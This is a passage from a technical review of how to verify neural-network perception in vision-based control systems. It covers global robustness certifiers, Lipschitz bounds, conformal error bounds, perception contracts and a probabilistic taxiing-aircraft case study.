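| 5/255 | sometimes above 0.14 | none seen |
| 10/255 | not reported | in about 17% of simulations |

The runs at 2/255 mainly test the measured inputs. The images come from the positions the car reaches while the attack disturbs it, and the car moves according to Webots rather than the simplified equations. If the nominal error or model error were far too low, these runs might have shown it. But the same simulator produced the training images and the model error, so the runs are weak evidence about a real camera on a real road.

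The published comparison also cannot confirm the numbers in the proof, because its threshold is 0.14, while the proof assumes that the error never exceeds 0.1298. An error of 0.135 would pass this test even though it would violate the proof's assumption and exceed the recomputed tolerance. Reporting the largest observed error would have been more useful.

Finding no unsafe states at 5/255 doesn't show that the car can tolerate perturbations of that size. An estimation error above the tolerance can lead to an unsafe state only if it is also badly timed. Under a constant error, the car settles at a slightly wrong gap and then follows at the lead car's speed. The car's speed reaches its upper limit only if the network underestimates the gap for about seven seconds and then overestimates it for just under two, while the lead car drives as fast as it can. A lead car that changes speed at random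 is unlikely to stay at its top speed for that whole time.

The attack is also fairly weak, because it takes a single step per image and usually finds smaller errors than projected gradient descent, which the researchers used on the digit networks. They don't say whether the attacker chose when to push the errors in each direction based on the car's motion. So a stronger or better-timed attack might cause unsafe states at 5/255, or at a perturbation bound only slightly above 2/255.

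The runs at 10/255 are more conclusive, because an unsafe state in simulation is a real counterexample. In this simulator, the largest perturbation the car can withstand is therefore below 10/255 and, if the measured inputs are right, at least 2/255. Part of this fivefold gap may arise because ε is a loose bound. Wang and colleagues could have estimated how loose it is by reporting the largest output deviation their attack produced at 2/255.

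## Do the bounds stay useful for networks of realistic size?

The car-following network takes a tiny image as input, and its certified bound was just small enough for the safety proof. Larger networks take longer to certify. More seriously, their certified bounds can become too large to be useful, even when attacks change the output only modestly.

### Working backward without a solver

Later in 2022, the same group replaced its algorithm with a faster one, GROCET (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*). GROCET keeps the difference variables but no longer solves linear programs, so the whole computation can run on a graphics processor.

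GROCET starts at the output and works backward. It writes the output difference as a weighted sum of the differences one layer earlier, replaces each ReLU's difference with one of its two bounding lines, and continues until only the input differences are left. The result has the form

output difference ≤ c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + … + d,

where Δᵢ is the change in the i-th input. No input changes by more than δ, so the right-hand side is at most δ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) + d. For the toy network with δ = 0.1, the formula is 0.375Δa − 0.125Δb + 0.2, and its largest value is 0.25. The earlier algorithm needed several linear programs to get the same number.

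The paper swaps the two lines, printing the upper one as the lower bound. For an incoming difference between −0.15 and 0.15, the printed version would require the neuron's output to change by at least 0.075 even when its input doesn't change. Wang and colleagues had the order right in the twin-network paper, so this is probably just a slip in the text.

If the bound is too loose, GROCET picks a neuron and repeats the calculation for two cases, one where the neuron's incoming difference is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. Each case leaves only one of the two wedges, and the worse of the two results is the new bound. As with refinement, branching this way on h₁ makes the toy network's bound exact, but branching on h₂ doesn't tighten it. The user can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

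### Usable bounds for digits, but not for photographs

Wang and colleagues ran GROCET on the three digit networks from the earlier tests and on two networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation bound was 2/255 for the digits and only 0.001 for the photographs. They report two outputs for each network, and the table shows the first.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Largest deviation found by attack | Earlier bound | GROCET bound | GROCET time | GROCET bound ÷ attack |
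|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 1,416 | 0.347 | 0.578 | 0.446 | 0.3 hours | 1.3 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 3,872 | 0.453 | 0.874 | 0.718 | 1.3 hours | 1.6 |
| Digits, 5 layers | 5,824 | 0.519 | 1.521 | 1.412 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 |
| Photographs, 6 layers | 6,352 | 0.817 | 291 | 261 | 1 hour | 319 |
| Photographs, 7 layers | 10,816 | 1.136 | 1,287 | 848 | 28 hours | 746 |

On the digits, GROCET's bounds are 6% to 30% tighter than the earlier ones and took less time to compute. On the larger photograph network, the bound is a third tighter but still too loose to be useful. After 28 hours, the worst-case deviation is known only to be between 1.136 and 848. If a network estimates distances between 0 and 100 m, its output can't change by more than 100 m, so a bound of 848 m would add no information.

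Unlike the earlier algorithm, GROCET doesn't check for neurons that are always on or always off, so restricting X to road scenes wouldn't improve its bound. The bound is proportional to δ, because halving δ halves every range and offset in the calculation. Reducing the bound from 848 to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000012. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly 1/3000 of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

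By the same proportionality, the bound at δ = 2/255 would be about 2,050 for the photograph network with 6,352 neurons, compared with 1.4 for the digit network with 5,824. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether a bound will be useful.

### How looseness grows from layer to layer

If a neuron's incoming difference Δy lies between −u and u, the two lines keep its output difference within 0.5u of 0.5Δy. The analysis can use the worst deviation in that range for every neuron independently.

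A neuron might add up 100 such differences, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. In a real network many of these contributions cancel. If their signs are random, the total is about as large as a single difference, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms, and 0.1 × √100 = 1. The computed bound must also cover the case where none of the free halves cancel, which gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.5u = 5u. The computed range grows at least fivefold in this layer, while the real difference stays about the same. After four such layers the range is more than 600 times too wide.

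These weights are invented, but they show how a few layers can produce a gap of several hundred. The weights matter as much as the depth. With weights of 0.01, the free halves would add up to only 0.5u and the range would not grow rapidly. The photograph networks have only one or two more layers than the deepest digit network, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the jump from 2.7 to 319.

Branching removes the slack at only one neuron at a time, so it can't keep up when thousands of neurons contribute.

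### Splitting differences in SABRE

RaVeN, a 2024 tool by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, reduces the slack by using what is known about each copy of the network as well as about their difference. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, it starts with the same two lines but also checks whether a neuron is certain to be on or off in either copy, so narrowing X does improve its bounds.

Fukuda and colleagues built a tool called SABRE on top of RaVeN. When RaVeN fails to settle a question, SABRE splits it by the sign of a neuron's difference, much as GROCET does. It chooses the neuron by estimating how much each split would tighten the bound on the output. Using these estimates on a traffic-sign network, SABRE settled 33 questions that RaVeN couldn't, but only 9 when it chose neurons at random.

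SABRE was tested on 817 questions, each about whether one output can change by more than a given amount, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours.

| Network | Neurons | Questions | Settled by RaVeN | Also settled by SABRE | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
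| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

Splitting on differences usually worked better than the standard method of splitting on whether a neuron is on or off in one copy. On the collision-avoidance network, the standard method settled only 12 additional questions. On the photographs, it settled 28 questions to SABRE's 23, and its advantage came from the smallest perturbations. At δ = 1/256 it settled 16 and SABRE 5, while at 3/256 it settled 4 and SABRE 8. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the photograph network has many more undecided neurons than the others, so each split improves the bound only slightly.

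SABRE also remains incomplete no matter how long it runs. Even when a neuron's incoming difference is known to be positive, its output difference can be anything from zero to that incoming difference, depending on whether the neuron is on.

These results are further from a precomputed bound than the neuron counts in the table make them look. For the image networks, X was a small box around one seed image, in which each pixel could differ from the seed by at most 2 to 12 brightness levels out of 256. All the images in such a box would look almost the same to a person. Covering all possible 28 × 28 digit images with the largest of these boxes would take about 11 brightness ranges per pixel, or about 11⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Only the collision-avoidance questions cover the network's operating ranges, and that network has five inputs.

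### What label checks can tell a controller

TwoSafe, the tool by Athavale and colleagues, covers large input domains, but for classifiers. A classifier can't keep the same label under every small perturbation, because some nearly identical inputs lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the labels to agree only when the network is confident about both inputs.

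TwoSafe represents the two inputs as zonotopes, the shapes described by a centre and a list of directions. Suppose an input runs from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1. The tool writes the two copies of this input as

0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05r,

where p, q and r each range from −1 to 1. Each copy can take any value from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05(q − r), never exceeds 0.1. If a proof fails, the tool halves the range of p, q or r and tries again. Simply cutting the input range at 0.5 would be unsound, because it would lose pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

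TwoSafe verified a network with 500 neurons and 561 inputs in 11 seconds, whereas an earlier tool by members of the same team handled up to 15 neurons. The network recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors, and the proof covers its whole input domain for δ = 0.001 and a confidence of at least 60%. With the same settings, a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons took almost two hours, and a particle classifier with 80 neurons was still unfinished after two hours. The developers of the 500-neuron network had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which probably helped make it the fastest of the three to verify.

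TwoSafe's proofs are of little use for an estimated distance, which has no classes and usually comes without a confidence. Raising the required confidence to 99% cut the tool's running time on the collision-avoidance network from almost two hours to 146 seconds, because it could then ignore more of the domain. A controller uses every estimate, so its safety proof must cover the uncertain ones too. TwoSafe's guarantee is also empty if no input reaches the required confidence, and Athavale and colleagues found none that did for the collision-avoidance network.

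The zonotopes would also apply to a distance estimate, since they bound the numerical difference between the two outputs before any label is used. Nobody has reported how tight those bounds would be.

The same caution applies to the verifier VHAGaR, which looks for the confidence above which a classifier is robust. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) reports an average gap of 1.9 between VHAGaR's upper and lower limits on this confidence after three hours, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier. GROCET, RaVeN and SABRE bound the change in a single numerical output, which is what a controller needs, although GROCET was tested only on classifier scores.

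### Multiplying the layers' norms

A method that needs much less computation multiplies the layers' norms. It is a variant of the crude bound, which multiplies each layer's largest total weight. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, measured as straight-line (Euclidean) length. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the product of all the layers' norms is an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant L. If the input changes by a length of at most s, the output changes by at most L × s.

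The toy network's two layers have norms of √1.25 ≈ 1.118 and √2 ≈ 1.414, so L is at most their product, about 1.58. If both inputs change by up to 0.1, the length of the change is at most 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141, and the output changes by at most 0.224. The exact maximum change is 0.2. Here, two norms and a multiplication give a tighter bound than GROCET's 0.25 without branching.

The product is usually looser, because the change that one layer stretches most isn't the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

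*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the trivial bound. A tighter method, LipSDP, covers all layers in one semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that is slower to solve than a linear program. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that LipSDP needs too much time and memory for deep networks, but that a layer-by-layer version called ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight.

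Some faster methods give up the guarantee. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) computes the norms 10 to 50 times faster by projecting each layer onto a few random directions. The result holds only with high probability, so it is not a certified bound, though it may be good enough for training.

Wang and colleagues again don't compare their bound with the trivial one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.001 makes a change of length 0.055. The trivial bound would be lower than GROCET's 848 if the product of the seven layers' norms were below about 15,300, or just under 4 per layer. The paper doesn't report the norms, so we can't tell whether the trivial bound, which takes a few minutes to work out, is better than the one that took 28 hours on a graphics processor.

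### A certifier with a proof of its own code

A certified bound can be wrong if the program that computed it is flawed. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several flaws in an earlier certifier based on layer norms. In one test, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The earlier certifier then rated 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found successful attacks on 8,682 of those images.

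They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether code meets its specification. Much of the work went into computing the norms. The usual method approaches a norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and therefore unsound. The Dafny program approaches it from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is never less than the norm, then tightens this bound by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose and correcting for the effect. For the toy network's first layer, the bound falls from 1.58 to 1.33, 1.22 and then 1.17, approaching the true norm of 1.118.

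The program computes these constants once. For each new image, it then checks whether the leading class is ahead of every other class by more than any allowed perturbation could erase. The check takes about 8 milliseconds regardless of network size, while exact verification often takes seconds or minutes per image.

Tobler and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The last column gives the largest δ that this limit covers if every pixel changes at once.

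| Images | Hidden neurons | Time to compute the constants | Test accuracy | Test images certified | Largest δ covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.7% | 0.011 |
| Clothing | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 83.7% | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,536 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 46.1% | 0.0025 |

Even on the photographs, the constants were small enough to certify almost half of the test images at 2.5 times the δ in GROCET's test. These networks are smaller, and the researchers trained them to have small Lipschitz constants. On the digits and the clothing, they are about as accurate as ordinary networks of the same kind, but on the photographs they are about 30 percentage points less accurate than the most advanced globally robust networks. Tobler and colleagues cite such networks, certified by unverified code, that classify 78.1% of the photographs both correctly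 and robustly at the same perturbation limit. They suggest that fully connected ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on these images.

For an estimated distance, the check on each image is unnecessary because L times the length of the perturbation can serve as ε. Engineers could use the verified code unchanged by giving the network a second output that is always zero, so that the difference between the two outputs is the estimated distance. The program so far handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, and its proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds.

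### Making the network less sensitive

If the bound is too large, engineers can also change the network. GROCET's formula for the bound is differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects it. Wang and colleagues added the width of the certified range to the quantity that training minimises.

On a digit network, this made little difference to the bounds and raised test accuracy from 95.8% to 96.9%. On the larger photograph network, it cut the bound from 848 to 55.8, but test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. Accuracy on the training images rose from 71.0% to 87.8%, so the new network probably overfitted. The researchers suspect this happened because they replaced the usual penalty on large weights with the new one. An obvious next test is to keep both penalties. The reduced bound is still about 50 times the deviation that attacks found in the original network.

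For control, a loss of accuracy matters because it raises the nominal error. In the car-following example, where the tolerance is 0.133, halving ε would let the nominal error rise from 0.076 to about 0.105 before the proof fails. Training for a smaller ε is worthwhile only if the nominal error increases by less than ε decreases.

Training can't guarantee that the bound will fall below a chosen value. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead repairs the network after training. It proves that if two nearby inputs give outputs that are too far apart, the network must be steep at some point between them. A ReLU network has a constant slope within each of its regions, so REGLO searches for regions that are too steep. It then makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that provably brings the deviation in those regions below the limit, and repeats the search in case the repair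 has made another region too steep.

Suppose the toy network's worst-case deviation has to fall from 0.2 to 0.15. Changing the output neuron's weight on h₂ from −1 to about −0.67 does this. But the change also raises the estimate for the input (0.5, 0.6) from 0.45 to 0.57, which could be a serious new error.

Fu and colleagues show that for ReLU networks their method always finds a repair if one exists. This guarantee is limited, because a network whose last weights are all zero always gives the same answer and so has an ε of zero. A repair's usefulness depends on how much accuracy the network loses. The exhaustive search for steep regions relies on mixed-integer programs, which become very slow for large networks. Random sampling is faster but can miss a steep region.

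### How far away is a real camera?

The largest network with a useful bound over its whole domain is the digit network with 5,824 neurons, and its bound is still 2.7 times the worst case that attacks found. A camera with 1920 × 1080 pixels delivers 6.2 million numbers per image, 1,800 times as many as the camera in the car-following example. One convolutional layer with 32 filters, applied at half that width and height, has 16.6 million ReLU neurons. If engineers first shrink the image to an eighth of its width and height, the same layer still has about 260,000, 24 times as many as GROCET's largest network.

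VGG16, the photograph classifier from the verification competition, has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons. Tools can check some of its properties for a single image, but none of the global methods has handled a network even a thousandth that size.

Multiplying norms remains feasible for much larger networks, and training can keep the norms small. But Euclidean length works poorly for large images. If every number in the 1920 × 1080 image changes by 2/255, the change has length 19.6. Suppose moving the car ahead from 20 m to 30 m changes 10,000 of the image's numbers by 0.5 each, which is a change of length 50. A network that estimates both distances correctly must change its output by 10 m over that length, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.2. The certified ε is at least 0.2 × 19.6, or about 3.9 m, however well the engineers train the network.

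A method that limits each pixel directly could give a much tighter bound. Changing the first image into the second in steps of 2/255 per pixel takes 64 steps, so at least one step must change the estimate by 0.16 m or more. An accurate network could have an ε as small as 0.16 m in this example, but no current method can certify a bound close to that for a network of this size.

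## How can the network's ordinary error be bounded as well?

Global robustness limits how much an estimate can change, but the estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the network in the car-following example estimated a gap of 1.2 for every image. Then ε would be zero for any perturbation, but the controller would hold the car at a speed of 0.4 whatever the lead car did. If the lead car slowed to 0.2, the gap would shrink from 1.2 to the safe limit of 0.5 in 3.5 seconds.

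A better verifier wouldn't bound the nominal error, because the weights alone don't determine it. If a mechanic fits a lens with a longer focal length, a picture that used to show a car 20 m away may now show one 30 m away, but the network's estimate for that picture stays the same.

A proof therefore needs a statement of what each image shows. A mathematical model of the camera can supply this for simple scenes, but such a model is hard to write for a real road. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that it is easy to state that a car must stay in its lane, but difficult to specify a lane in terms of pixel brightness.

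The car-following proof used the largest error in its data set, 0.0730, and assumed that no later image would produce a larger one. Statistics can replace this assumption with a stated probability.

### Ranking a new error among old ones

Suppose engineers record the network's error on 19 clean images and then take a twentieth. If the 20 images were equally likely to come in any order, the twentieth image's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The probability that it is no larger than the largest of the first 19 is then at least 95%. Engineers can use this argument, called conformal prediction, without knowing anything about the network or how its errors are distributed.

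With N recorded errors and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest recorded error, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For N = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest error. If k exceeds N, there are too few data for any finite bound.

The condition that nothing sets the new error apart is called exchangeability. Formally, every ordering of the N + 1 errors must be equally likely. This fails if the recorded images show summer and the car drives in winter, or if the network was trained on the recorded images.

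A bound that is very likely to hold for the next image may also fail over a long drive. Suppose 0.0730 were the largest error on 100,000 fresh images. The error on the next image would then exceed it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,001. But a car that takes ten images per second takes another 100,000 in 2.8 hours. If all 200,000 images were exchangeable, the largest error would be equally likely to fall in either half, so there would be an even chance of an error above 0.0730 during that drive. The car-following proof fails if an error exceeds 0.0730 by just 4%.

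Successive images from one drive aren't exchangeable with separately collected ones, because they look nearly alike and tend to share the same error. The usual remedy is to treat a whole drive as one sample and record only its largest error. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) takes this approach. The error in a new drive then stays within the bound at every sampling time with probability at least 1 − α, however the errors within a drive depend on one another. The disadvantage is that each drive counts as only one sample. To limit the probability of failure to one in a million per drive, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration drives, each with the true state recorded.

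### Different bounds for different places

A single error bound for the whole drive has to cover the places where the network is least accurate. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into regions and give each its own bound.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A convolutional network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 greyscale image, and a small second network chooses the thrust from that estimate and the true velocity. The researchers trained the perception network on images with varied contrast, then blurred the images in 4,000 simulated runs. The resulting errors were much larger on some parts of the track than on others.

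A run's score in each region is the largest error the network makes while the car is there. The regions must share the accepted failure probability, because the chance that at least one bound fails can be as large as the sum of the bounds' individual chances of failing. With α = 5% split equally among seven regions, each region's bound may fail in 0.71% of runs. If all 1,500 calibration runs pass through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest score. With only one region, the bound would be the 75th-largest. Adding regions therefore helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to make up for using a higher-ranked score in each.

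A genetic algorithm decides where to cut the track into regions. It starts with random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, then recombines and alters them over many rounds. Better cuts give small bounds in regions the car visits often and in the early steps of a run, because early over-approximation grows through all the later steps. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the regions and a separate 1,500 to calculate the bounds. Using the same runs for both would have fitted the regions to those runs, so a new run would no longer have been exchangeable with them.

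The last stage is a worst-case analysis, in which a program computes the car's reachable sets, allowing any error within the bound for the region the car is in. If the errors stay within their bounds throughout a run, the car stays within the reachable sets, so the 95% guarantee for the errors also holds for the car's motion.

With one bound for the whole track, the widest reachable set spanned 0.939 units of a 1.8-unit track. Using a separate bound for each of seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203 units, and using seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115. In Waite and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that gives each time step its own bound had a widest set of 0.225 units.

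That comparison overstated the new method's advantage. The same group's follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, gave the time-based method more runs for tuning, and its widest set shrank to 0.177. The table shows the follow-up's results for equal shares of the failure probability.

| Error bounds | Widest reachable set | Sum of widths over 90 steps | Verification time |
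|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 9.8 | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 0.168 | 5.3 | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 4.4 | 256 hours |
| Best time-based bounds | 0.177 | 5.5 | 48 hours |

Seven regions still give clearly smaller sets, but computing them takes five times as long. When a reachable set lies across the border between two regions, the program has to follow both cases separately, which multiplies the number of cases.

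The gain nearly vanished in the follow-up's second test, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. The car measures distances with 21 laser beams (LiDAR). A network uses these distances to estimate how far the car is from its intended path and heading, and a particle filter combines this estimate with earlier ones. The calibration measures the error in the filter's output over whole runs, so the bound covers the filter as well as the network.

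The best region-based bounds gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based ones. The verified distance to the nearest wall was about 21 cm instead of 20 cm. The difference is probably small because all the cars start close together with the same throttle and reach the corner at about the same time, so a time-based bound already separates the corner from the straight. Regions should help more where cars reach the difficult places at different times, as in traffic, but neither test covers that.

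In new test runs of Mountain Car, the best time-based bounds held in 94.2% of cases, slightly below the guaranteed 95%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the 95% is an average over all calibration sets the researchers might have drawn, and a particular set can give somewhat less.

### Can a certified ε be added to a conformal bound?

Adding ε to an error bound calibrated on clean drives gives a total, η, that is arithmetically correct for each image but may not hold with the calibrated probability under attack. An attacker who shifts the estimates also steers the car to places it would rarely visit otherwise, so its images, even before the attack alters them, no longer resemble those from the calibration drives. The nominal error may be larger in those places, and the clean drives contain little data about them.

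A sounder way would be to sample surroundings instead of drives. In a simulator, engineers could draw random combinations of weather, road and lead car, and for each one record the network's largest error across all the gaps the car might have. The resulting bound q would hold in new surroundings with a probability of at least 1 − α wherever the car went. An attacker who can change pixels but not the surroundings couldn't invalidate it, and q + ε would be a valid η with that probability. This works only if the tested gaps are spaced closely enough and the image depends only on the gap and the surroundings.

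Because of the same dependence, conformal bounds only partly separate perception from control. Analyzing the controller requires only the bounds, but Waite and colleagues calibrated them on runs with one controller. A different controller would take the car along different paths and require new runs. The researchers leave this case, and the step from simulation to a real vehicle, to future work.

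The guarantee is also much weaker than the "always safe" guarantee of the car-following proof. It covers one run of 90 steps and allows the bounds to fail in one run in 20. Over a continuous drive, these failure probabilities add up.

### Working backward from the safety requirement

One can also ask how large an error would be harmless in each state. Take the one-dimensional car again, with x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] − 0.5e + w, disturbances of up to 0.6 m and a safe set of [−3, 3]. The next state is safe for every disturbance if |0.5x − 0.5e| is at most 2.4, which holds whenever

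|e| ≤ 4.8 − |x|.

The tolerable error is 1.8 m at the edge of the safe set, as in the first section, and 4.8 m at the centre. A single tolerance has to be small enough for the edge, but a limit that depends on the state allows much larger errors where they do no harm.

Such a limit is called a perception contract. If every estimate stays within it, the car is guaranteed to be safe. Engineers test separately whether the estimates do stay within it.

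In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) compute contracts for systems with several state variables. They divide the states into a grid of cells and, in each cell, fit a linear relation between the true values and the network's estimates, which captures any systematic bias. An optimiser then searches among the estimates that would break the safety requirement in the next step for the one closest to the fitted value. The distance between the two is the cell's safe radius, because any estimate closer to the fitted value would not break the requirement.

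Finally, they measure the precision, the share of the network's actual estimates that fall within the radius. With 300 test images per cell, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. At that confidence, a cell with a measured precision of 95% has a true precision of at least 88.8% for images drawn the same way as the test images.

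### Lanes and rows of corn

The first case study simulates an electric car keeping to its lane at 2.8 m/s. Its perception system is LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network that takes 512 × 256 colour images. The test images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Computing all the radii took between 5 and 23 minutes, depending on the grid.

On the finest grid, with 160 cells, several cells had a precision above 90%. Finer grids and fewer types of road both raised the precision. It was lowest around the centre of the lane, even though the car is safest there, because the researchers required that the car's deviation from the ideal position and heading never increase. A car with no deviation can meet this requirement only with a perfect estimate. When the researchers required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the low-precision area in the centre disappeared,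 while cells with truly unsafe states still had low precision.

The second case study, a robot that drives between rows of crops, showed the same pattern. The robot hits the plants if it strays more than 38 cm from the middle. Its test images cover five kinds of field, from young corn to late tobacco.

A precision of 90% is far too low to prove that a moving car is safe. The lane-keeping controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so in a cell with this precision about one estimate per second falls outside the contract. Most of these errors probably do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover them.

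By a simple calculation, a 99% chance of a whole minute without such an error requires an error rate of at most one in 60,000 images. To show this with 90% confidence, engineers would need to test about 138,000 images in each cell and find no errors outside the contract. This also assumes that the test images resemble the ones the car will meet. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and surroundings uniformly, and they warn against reading the precision as a probability that the system is safe.

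Later work applied contracts to harder systems but did not remove this limit. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers an aircraft landing by camera (6 state variables) and a drone flying through gates (12). Its algorithm refines the contract using both data and the safety requirement, and can find conditions, such as a low sun, in which the system may be unsafe. Miao and colleagues still use testing to check that the real perception system conforms to its contract, because the system and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof.

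To include a certified ε in a contract, engineers subtract it from every cell's error radius and repeat the count using only clean images. If a cell allows an error of 1.8 m and a perturbation can shift the estimate by at most 0.5 m, the network's clean estimate must be within 1.3 m of the true value. The proof covers every perturbation within δ, provided the clean estimates stay within the smaller radii. If ε is larger than a cell's radius, no network with that ε can satisfy the contract there.

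With contracts, engineers can reuse the same test images when the controller changes, because the images come from chosen positions rather than from drives. They still need to compute new radii, which depend on the controller and the equations of motion.

### A taxiing aircraft and its confusion table

One can estimate how often each error occurs and calculate the risk for the whole system, instead of limiting the error. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a 360 × 200 pixel image and estimates the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of its direction.

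The researchers divided the position into five ranges and the heading into three. They replaced the camera and the network with tables that give the probability of each reading for each true state. The probabilities come from 11,108 labelled images. This is the table for the heading.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
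| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet placed the heading in the correct range for 70% of the images and the position for 62%. The whole system can be modeled from these tables, a simple controller and simplified equations of motion as a Markov chain, which moves between a few states with fixed probabilities. A model checker, which examines all the paths through such a model, can calculate the risk over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, regardless of the network's size.

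Păsăreanu and colleagues publish the full model in an extended version of the paper, so readers can repeat the calculation. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and heads straight, it has about a 10% chance of exceeding the heading limit within ten control steps, and about an 8% chance of leaving the taxiway. These figures come from a crude model of an early prototype, and the industrial partner cared more about the trends than the exact values.

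The researchers also added a check that rejects an image if the activity of certain neurons matches patterns typical of large errors. It rejects 18% of the images, and the system takes a new one after each rejection. Accuracy on the remaining images rises to 76% for the heading and 66% for the position, and each of the two risks falls below 5% over ten steps. But the model gives every new image the same 82% chance of passing. An image taken a moment later in the same light might well fail for the same reason, so the aircraft may have to hand over to its pilot more often than the model predicts.

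The same assumption affects the main result. The model treats the network's errors on successive images as independent, so the probability of misreading a straight heading as left five times in a row is 0.304⁵, or about 0.3%. If the misreadings came entirely from certain lighting conditions, the same table would be consistent with a network that misreads every image on 30% of its trips. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Whole-run conformal bounds avoid this problem because they allow any dependence within a run.

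The resulting probability therefore holds only if the images are representative and the errors are independent. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but their tool could handle no more than three control steps within two hours. They describe the analysis as average-case, not worst-case.

### What the worst case looks like

A worst-case version leaves out the probabilities and allows every misreading in the table at any time. Two misreadings are enough to make the aircraft unsafe. The aircraft starts on the centreline, and the network reads the aircraft's straight heading as left, so the controller turns it right. If the network then reads the rightward heading as left and still places the aircraft on the centreline, the controller turns it further right, past the heading limit. This sequence has a probability of just under 1% in the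 probabilistic model, but a worst-case analysis shows only that the system is unsafe.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the controller instead and works out which sequences of readings keep a taxiing aircraft safe. The resulting condition doesn't depend on which network the aircraft uses, and any network that satisfies it is guaranteed to be safe in the model. It is also the weakest such condition, so it excludes no network that would be safe in the model.

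Both versions keep perception and control separate, so engineers can replace the table or the controller without changing the other. But they can't simply add a certified ε to a table of probabilities. The border between "straight" and "right" is at 11.7°. If ε is 2° and the network estimates 10.5° from a clean image, an attacker can choose between the two readings. The table's entries then depend on the attacker's choices as well as on chance, and the model checker has to find the choices that maximize the risk. Păsăreanu and colleagues didn't include such an attacker.

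## What if the image changes by more than a small shift in each pixel?

The certified ε holds only for images in which no pixel changes by more than δ. In the car-following example, δ was 2/255, a change too faint to see. Glare, rain on the lens, a sticker on the lead car or a bump that tilts the camera all change some pixels far more than that, so the certificate no longer applies.

### Why a larger δ doesn't help

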